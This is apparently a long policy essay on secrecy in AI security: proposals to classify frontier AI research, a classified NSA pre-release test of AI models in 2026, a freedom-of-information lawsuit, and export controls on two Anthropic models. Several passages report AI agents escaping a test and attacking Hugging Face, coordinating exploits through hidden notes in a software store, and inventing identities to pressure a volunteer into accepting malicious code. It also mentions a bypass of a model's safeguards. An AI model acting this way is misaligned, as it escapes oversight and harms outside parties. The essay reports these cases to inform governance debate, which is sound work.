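The first option, the strictest of the four regimes, was judged the most likely to withstand foreign states and the most expensive for industry. It also protects whistleblowers and provides for public disclosure when a company fails to comply, so it would increase outside scrutiny of developers' security in at least some respects.

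### The case for making research a state secret

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to become able to do AI research, and feared that China would steal such a system just before it began to improve its successors quickly. China could then start the same process, and the American lead would vanish. He saw secrecy as a safety measure because he thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a race in which neither side would have time for caution.

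He wanted researchers to hold security clearances and work in secure facilities for classified work (SCIFs), under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The NSA or a similar body would test the defences. He thought this would be possible only with government help, because a company cannot threaten leakers with prison or investigate staff as an intelligence agency can. As a precedent, he cited the graphite measurement that physicists in America withheld in 1940.

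Aschenbrenner is persuasive about incentives. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose to a rival that does not, so all of them may do too little about security unless someone imposes the same rule on everyone. His claim that the leader would use its lead to improve safety is weaker. The United States led in nuclear weapons for decades, and its armed services were still slow to install safety devices that their own laboratories had developed. He also acknowledged that the government's security record is imperfect, and his examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the government.

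*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats AI as a national security matter. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. They want governments to keep the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and rogue states, as they do with nuclear material. They expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance.

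Deterrence of this kind works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends transparency about data centres. A completely closed American project would make deterrence harder, because a rival that could not see inside might assume the worst and attack. The paper is therefore a better argument for guarding model weights than for hiding whole research programmes.

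*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes state secrecy for AI, with rules that depend on a model's risk. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who had earlier written a book about the failures of American open-government laws, says he values transparency deeply but thinks it cannot stop Chinese espionage. His proposal divides models into three tiers. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to evaluate them for safety and be open about their work, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, a new classification system would treat both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, and staff would need federal clearances.

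Grading secrecy by risk avoids the main problem with applying the born-secret rule for nuclear information to AI, which is that it would cover harmless and dangerous methods alike. But Arnold would assign models to tiers partly by their ability to make decisions autonomously, plan strategically and preserve their goals when someone tries to change them. Researchers who study loss of control look for the same traits, so the models they most need to examine would be the most secret. Arnold does not say whether outsiders would learn the results of safety tests in the top tier.

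### What compartments and clearances would cost

A compartment is a group of people who are allowed to know about one subject but not to discuss it with anyone outside the group. Compartments limit what a single spy can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make them the central principle for protecting methods, but admit that banning people from working in several top compartments is particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

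The same rule could slow the search for faults. If a company's testers notice that a new model hides its mistakes, the cause may lie in how another team rewarded the model during training. Without compartments, the testers could ask that team the same day, but with them they would first need permission to learn what the reward was. The SL5 draft would also require researchers who study a model's internal workings directly to work inside the weight enclaves, where they could run only code the company had already tested and approved.

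The barriers would also have some safety benefits. The slow connection that hinders a human thief would also hinder a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer, and Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models among the insider threats. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks probably depends on how quickly a safety team can get permission to work across compartments.

Formal clearances would also exclude foreign staff. The United States can in rare cases give a foreign citizen limited access to classified information, but not at Top Secret level. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, about 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and the leading developers do not appear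 to publish how many of their staff are foreign citizens, but a sudden clearance requirement would probably remove a large share of the people who understand the models. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, so its British staff would need clearances from the British government and an agreement between Britain and the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make immigration easier for AI scientists, which would be hard to combine with a clearance requirement.

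Safety findings would also spread more slowly between companies. An engineer who discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive can now, with the employer's permission, publish the result or call someone at a rival firm. If the finding were classified, the engineer could not share it with anyone who lacked a clearance. Nobody appears to have measured the likely delay for AI, but a company that trained a model in the meantime could make the same mistake.

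Independent testers would need clearances too. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then examined what had gone wrong, according to *Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026). The SL5 draft allows escorted visitors, so physical security alone would not have excluded them. But if the incident had been classified, OpenAI could have invited only people with clearances, who would have needed official permission to publish their conclusions.

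### Whistleblowers once the facts are classified

An employee who believes that a developer is ignoring a danger has limited protection even now. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a California statute as the most important existing law. The statute protects workers who report a breach of the law to the government or within their company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53 has partly filled this gap since January 2026, for staff whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks.

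A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes it as the first federal protection written specifically for them. The bill covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to the public even if no law has been broken. LawAI says it also covers reports of security flaws that could let a foreign state steal weights or methods. An employee could therefore report weak security as well as inadequate testing.

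The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and classification would make many disclosures unlawful. An employee who gave a classified test result to a journalist or an outside scientist could go to prison, even if the result revealed a serious danger. The employee could still approach an inspector general or, through set procedures, the congressional intelligence committees. These officials can act on a complaint, but they would need experts with clearances to judge technical claims about a model's behaviour.

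An employee in a classified laboratory could also lose their security clearance, and with it their job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a decision to deny or revoke a clearance, and later courts have mostly been reluctant to do so too. By contrast, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI could argue in public about his dismissal in 2024 because the government had not classified the subject. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him partly because he sent its board a memo about weak security, while the company denied that his concerns were the reason.

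### Guarding weights without hiding findings

Weights and safety findings are easy to separate physically. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection out of its enclave carries one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take about five and a half years, while sending out a three-megabyte test report would take under five minutes. Staff would have to check that nobody had hidden other data in the report, but they could then publish it without weakening the protection of the weights.

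Thiergart and colleagues show that even the highest security level, SL5, can be described without classification. They adapted the government's rules for secure rooms, replacing "classified information" with "SL5-protected information" and government clearances with a company's own vetting. The company's security chief would approve the building. A company that vets its own staff can admit a foreign citizen it trusts and publish a finding without first asking an agency.

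They leave open whether private vetting could catch a foreign state's agents, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. This possible need for government help is the best reason to think that securing weights requires some official secrecy. But most of the secrets, such as the name of a suspected agent or how a foreign intelligence service operates, would pass from the government to the company. An AI Frontiers article cites an Energy Department programme that already shares threat intelligence with operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends similar help for AI developers, perhaps with clearances for key staff, and also recommends that the government require developers to be more open about their internal models. A few security officers with clearances could receive the intelligence while the safety researchers worked without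 clearances.

Aschenbrenner gave quantitative trading firms as an example of private secrecy that works. Their employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, he wrote, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thought similar measures would be enough against ordinary industrial espionage, but not against a state that made theft its first priority.

Methods are the difficult case because safety research and ordinary AI research often use the same ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. Safety researchers helped develop the technique and published it in 2017, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. The government might have kept it secret under a rule that classified valuable training methods. A developer can often report how frequently and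 under what conditions a model deceived its testers without revealing how it trained the model. But engineers elsewhere cannot tell from such a report whether their own training would produce the same fault, so developers who protect their methods withhold some safety knowledge even without classification.

### Critics of the military approach

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue that talk of an arms race has lowered safety standards. They contrast AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the everyday risks people accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He believed that in a democracy, experts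 should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make that decision themselves and use competition with China to justify it.

Their main concern is the military use of unreliable AI, and they do not show that guarding model weights lowers any standard. They may also judge the nuclear age too favourably, since the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its worst accident estimates for about eight years. But that history supports their point about who should decide what risk is acceptable, because citizens cannot make that choice if the estimate is secret.

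In early 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considered securitisation avoidable. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he observed that the Pentagon was spending little on advanced AI and that President Trump had presented a $500 billion computing project almost entirely in civilian terms. He suspected that predictions of a military takeover were helping to bring one about, because policy groups adapted their work to the predicted future. Some of those predicting it also stood to gain. Large developers could shut out new competitors, defence suppliers could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who disliked regulation.

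Leicht expected the change to be hard to reverse, and warned that officials could dismiss any outside expert as ignorant of the real, secret capabilities. By the time he wrote *Locked Down*, he thought securitisation would happen anyway. The later essay gives less support to the idea that talk alone produced the change, because officials had real dangers to respond to, including models that had broken into outside systems. He now wants to limit how far power concentrates by keeping civilian agencies and outside evaluators involved and protecting whistleblowers. He thinks classification strengthens the intelligence agencies' claim that only they have the expertise, because nobody else can check it.

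Other critics of Aschenbrenner rely on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who in 2023 compared ten issues that people had called threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that efforts to deal with these issues tended to fail when the great powers came to see them as matters of national survival. After 1945, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy. One critic counted 31 references to national security in *Situational Awareness* and six to humanity, and feared that such language would rule out a pause or a joint international project.

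Ten cases is a small sample, and the causation may be reversed, since governments may turn to national security after cooperation has failed. The critics also accept that governments could keep model weights from spreading and improve computer security through ordinary politics, without treating AI development as a contest for national survival.

### Safety checks inside a government project

Some researchers have asked how to reduce the danger if the government takes over AI development anyway. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She considered a single project under direct US government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. She took no position on whether the government should create one.

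She recommends seven features:

- Technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power and whenever such an ability appeared. They would also have a protected channel for dissent.
- Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage would need a positive case that it was safe.
- A board of technical experts would have legal power from Congress to approve or block new training runs.
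- Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division would follow rival projects and prepare for crises, including the theft of weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- The board would set limits on how much authority AI systems could have in the project's own research.

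Her dissent channel would have to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative could speak for the employee to keep the complaint anonymous. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than a "substantial and specific" danger.

For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a secret American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1959, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. A closed system can therefore carry a warning upwards very quickly, but CRITIC was not designed to inform outsiders, and neither are most of her seven features. If the project were classified, an engineer at another company would not learn of a dangerous fault through these features unless the project's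 leaders decided to disclose it.

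## The classified US test for frontier models, June to December 2026

Since June 2026, the US government has examined some private companies' AI models before release, under rules that are mostly secret. The policy followed Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June and gave the NSA the leading role.

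### How the order works

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government networks and has attracted little criticism. The test for frontier models is in section 3 of the text published by the White House. Officials had until 1 August to prepare these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
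2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure.

The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The text is unclear about who decides whether a particular model exceeds the threshold, but most commentators assume the director does.

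An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony. He did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

But the 30 days cover only the time before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. A developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

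Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because the order cites no statute and courts would quickly block a licensing scheme that lacked one. The scheme is still not entirely voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, observed that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the designation. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under it.

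In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The order provides no new money for the work.

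### What the order classifies

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. That process produces the threshold, which reporters have also treated as classified. The order allows the NSA and its partners to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", not only with the company whose model they tested.

The order does not classify the framework (the terms on which developers submit models), the names of the trusted partners, the list of covered models or the fact that a review has taken place. Some of these could still become classified through derivative classification. For example, if the framework stated the threshold, that part of it would be classified.

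Developers may know little about the test that they have to pass. Merve Hickok, who leads research at the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, expects participating companies to learn their own scores. But Hickok (2026) adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that engineers who built the model but lack clearances may not be told. Many of the people who defend power companies and hospitals against hackers may not be told either, although the order is meant to help them.

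### A release delayed before the framework existed

The government was influencing releases before it had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. OpenAI said publicly that it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July reporters learned that officials had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day.

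Think tanks that rarely agree saw these events the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group close to conservative technology policy, described the scheme as involuntary approval in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. The Center thought OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

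This inference is reasonable, though OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about the model. The delay lasted about two weeks, and the public could at least discuss the decision because OpenAI announced the restriction and the reason for it. Companies that receive such requests in the future are free not to disclose them.

### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told reporters that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. At this stage the framework appeared to be unclassified but unpublished, like the study of AI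 vulnerabilities that the national standards institute did not release.

Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

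What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended or were briefed:

- The framework covers models that are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, and that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two terms.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and not at an early stage of training.
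- Several parts of the administration carry out the review together.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps a detailed log of access, and employees have only limited access to it.

Nolan took the last provision to mean that a company's own staff could hardly use the model while the government tested it. That would be a substantial change, because developers often use a new model in their own work for weeks or months before releasing it, and outsiders rarely learn how they use it. It would also be expensive for a company that relies on its latest model to write software. But if the provision applies only to the copy the government tests, it is an ordinary security precaution. Publishing the text would show which reading is correct.

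The exemption for open-weight models, which anyone may download, is harder to justify. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported it the day after the meeting. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told a security conference he wanted American open models to become the world's first choice. Exempting them may serve that aim by sparing their developers a review. But a test before release is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model if someone finds a danger after release.

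The exemption makes less difference for Chinese open-weight models, whose developers probably would not have volunteered for an NSA test. American agencies can download those models and test them without permission, but only after release, when anyone else can download them too. Smaller American developers doubt that the exemption helps them. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and that they did not know whether they could submit an open model for testing.

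### The NSA as a user of the models

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy on government computers, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model.

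He had reasons for wanting access that were unrelated to the safety review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. Officials told *The New York Times* that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

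The national laboratories that tested Claude for nuclear knowledge were also customers of AI companies, but the NSA has a sharper conflict of interest. The weapons laboratories do not want a chatbot that explains bombs to the public, and they have little use for one themselves. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so the ability that makes a model dangerous under the order also makes it useful to the agency. If the model finds an unknown flaw in common software during the review, the agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it in its own operations. The government has an interagency procedure for deciding whether to tell the software's maker, but its decisions are mostly secret.

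None of this shows that the NSA has misjudged a model, but its interest could lead it to clear a model quickly so that its staff can use the commercial version, or to prolong a period in which few others have it. An outside check would therefore be useful, but the order doesn't provide for one. Hickok found no requirement to give Congress an unclassified summary and no role for the Government Accountability Office.

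### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that it also wanted to know which companies took part and what law authorised the review. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to the secrecy.

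The science office answered within two weeks with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the correspondence. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request for the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

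On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the index that came with it, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. There were 30 records with 60 pages in total:

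| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another federal law), 5 (privileged communications) |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

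The claim that the framework is classified does not fit easily with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely about a document that was secret all along. Or officials may have classified it after the request arrived, which Executive Order 13526 permits only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification. A third possibility is that the secret threshold appears in one passage of the framework. The Act would then normally require the government to release the rest, but the government said in its letter that no part could reasonably be separated.

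The letter also warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three degrees of damage in Executive Order 13526, the highest of which is "exceptionally grave". This may just be careless drafting, but a judge reviewing the claim will want to know when an official classified the document and at what level.

The government has invoked Exemptions 3 and 5 as well. Exemption 5 protects internal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that this protection does not cover the policies an agency actually applies. The government also claims a privilege for communications with the president, which is broader and can cover a final document. For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about computer threats. That does not seem to describe a framework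 written by officials. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, one day before OpenAI's restricted preview and five weeks before the framework was complete. Kosiba's remarks had left it unclear whether the programme was operating, but the messages show that officials were clearing partners for early access to at least one covered model throughout the summer. The government said it had taken the partners' names from confidential customer lists, so it seems to have chosen mostly from the developers' existing customers. The only record it identified on legal authority was a draft of the order itself.

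Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. British testers have examined American models before release, and the unpublished terms could restrict that work without anyone outside the scheme knowing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump moved the coordination of AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies by naming Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as head of a new task force. Clayton oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Trump calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;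 and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross will oversee a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, and Michael will build a system through which companies report break-ins, misbehaving models and other incidents to the government.

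The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". An early warning system could do a great deal of good, depending on who receives the reports after the Pentagon. Classification tends to keep developers from learning about problems that others have reported. The system would fix this if it passed an anonymised description to other developers within days, but not if it informed only officials. The task force does not appear to have announced which it intends.

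The task force's membership is less one-sided than its leadership. Two of the four officials come from civilian agencies, and Trump promised that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. But neither agency specialises in testing AI, and most of the people the task force plans to consult have no security clearances.

### The report of rejected models

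VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reported that the government asked companies to pause some research on cryptography.

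This article is the only source for the claim about rejected models. VandeHei does not name the models, the companies or his sources, give dates, or explain what a rejection consisted of. The number may include cases already public, since the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 would make three. In that case, only the word "rejected" would be new. If he means other models, officials have stopped releases that are unknown outside the government and the companies.

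The testing scheme may be voluntary in form only. A company might withdraw a model because the NSA convinced it of a danger, as intended, or because it feared export controls or the loss of government contracts. Outsiders could not tell which. The order gives officials no power to reject a model, so there would be no written decision, and a company would struggle to find anything to challenge in court. A judge can usually review an agency's final action, but a phone call asking a company to wait may not count as one. A company that sued would also still need the agency's goodwill for its next model.

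Secret rejections would also hurt safety research, because developers of similar models would not learn of a new danger and outsiders could not catch the NSA's mistakes. VandeHei approves of the government's conduct, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, because keeping a dangerous hacking tool off the market is the most valuable thing a review could do. But he admits it is unclear why the administration keeps this part of its work hidden.

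### Arguments over the secrecy

The critics want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger, enforceable rules, said a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies competition with China, wrote that the United States "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on civilian oversight, wants the work done by an agency that people can question.

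They agree only that the administration should publish the framework. Opponents of regulation also dislike the secrecy, so it cannot be defended as a way of avoiding regulation. Thierer's practical objection is that a company can plan more easily for a strict rule it can read than for a lenient one that officials may interpret differently next month.

Defenders have a good argument for hiding the test itself. Hickok, though a critic, accepts that a secret benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also has the usual benefits for a test, such as keeping the questions out of training data. The best tasks may also depend on methods the NSA itself uses.

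Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. A precise pass mark might help a developer keep a model just below it, but developers who take part can already learn how their models score. Officials could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the tasks and scores secret. Foreign governments would learn roughly what worries the United States, but Trump's officials have discussed those worries at conferences anyway.

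Keeping the names of trusted partners secret has one clear advantage, which is that it helps protect unreleased models from theft. A hacker could use a list of partners to look for the least careful one, which may be easier to steal from than the developer. This reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners or to the number chosen in each industry. Early access is worth money, and Just Security noted that a law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies to improve their chances of selection. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical government that gave one political party early access before an election and refused the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but unpublished criteria make it harder to rule out.

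Cairncross defended the scheme's informality in August, arguing that formal rules would be obsolete within 48 hours and that the government needed a "flexible, adaptable structure". In September he said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", as CyberScoop reported. Both points are fair, since models change faster than agencies can write regulations, and defenders benefit from repairing their systems before attackers get the same tool. But officials can publish a seven-page document and still revise it whenever they like. The scheme gains time by keeping the model away from attackers, and publishing the terms would not shorten that time.

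The other main argument, which VandeHei makes, is that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models and find their faults. He overstates this, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, was already evaluating models before release when Trump signed the order. The NSA does have secret tools, long experience of breaking into networks and knowledge of how foreign hackers operate, which a civilian unit lacks. It probably could not use all of these in a public test. Like the nuclear specialists who examined Claude, the NSA needs some secrecy to contribute, but this applies to the tasks and methods and not obviously to the rest of the test.

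Hickok would have had CAISI write a public standard for evaluations. But days after the order, news came that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American intelligence agency to certify the AI systems they use. Such distrust may become the most expensive consequence of the NSA's role for companies that hope to sell American models abroad, however good the agency's tests are.

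### What a hacking test leaves out

Executive Order 14409 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Other agencies test for some non-cyber dangers by agreement with companies, with the NNSA covering nuclear weapons and CAISI covering biological and chemical weapons. The order sets no threshold for those tests, which have no 30-day period and are not used to select partners. The framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, so officials may look beyond cyber capabilities in practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

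The order's test also measures what a model can do when asked, whereas the incidents of summer 2026 mostly concerned what models did unasked. In August the British AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code in a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test to real targets.

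A high score on a hacking benchmark would have shown that these models could do such damage, but not that they were likely to. Two models with equal skill may differ greatly in how readily they exceed their instructions, yet both would fall on the same side of the NSA's threshold.

The timing of the test leaves another gap. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face back to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The agents later used the store like a message board to share partial exploits and divide up the work. This happened inside the company long before a model was ready for launch, and developers will reportedly submit only models close to launch. Limiting staff access during the review would not help either, because the harm could occur months before the review began.

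The Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a study that is to cover biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as computer security, so the government may extend its tests to those subjects. The NSA's special knowledge would be less useful there, and if officials applied the same secrecy, they would exclude the outside experts who have the most to contribute.

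## Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department instead used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's most capable models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

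Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a government official recalls spending hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic instead recalls a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat".

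At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026). In export law a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement also covered people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

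On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

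Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, only some American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use the model, although no order was in force.

### Closing a product without classifying it

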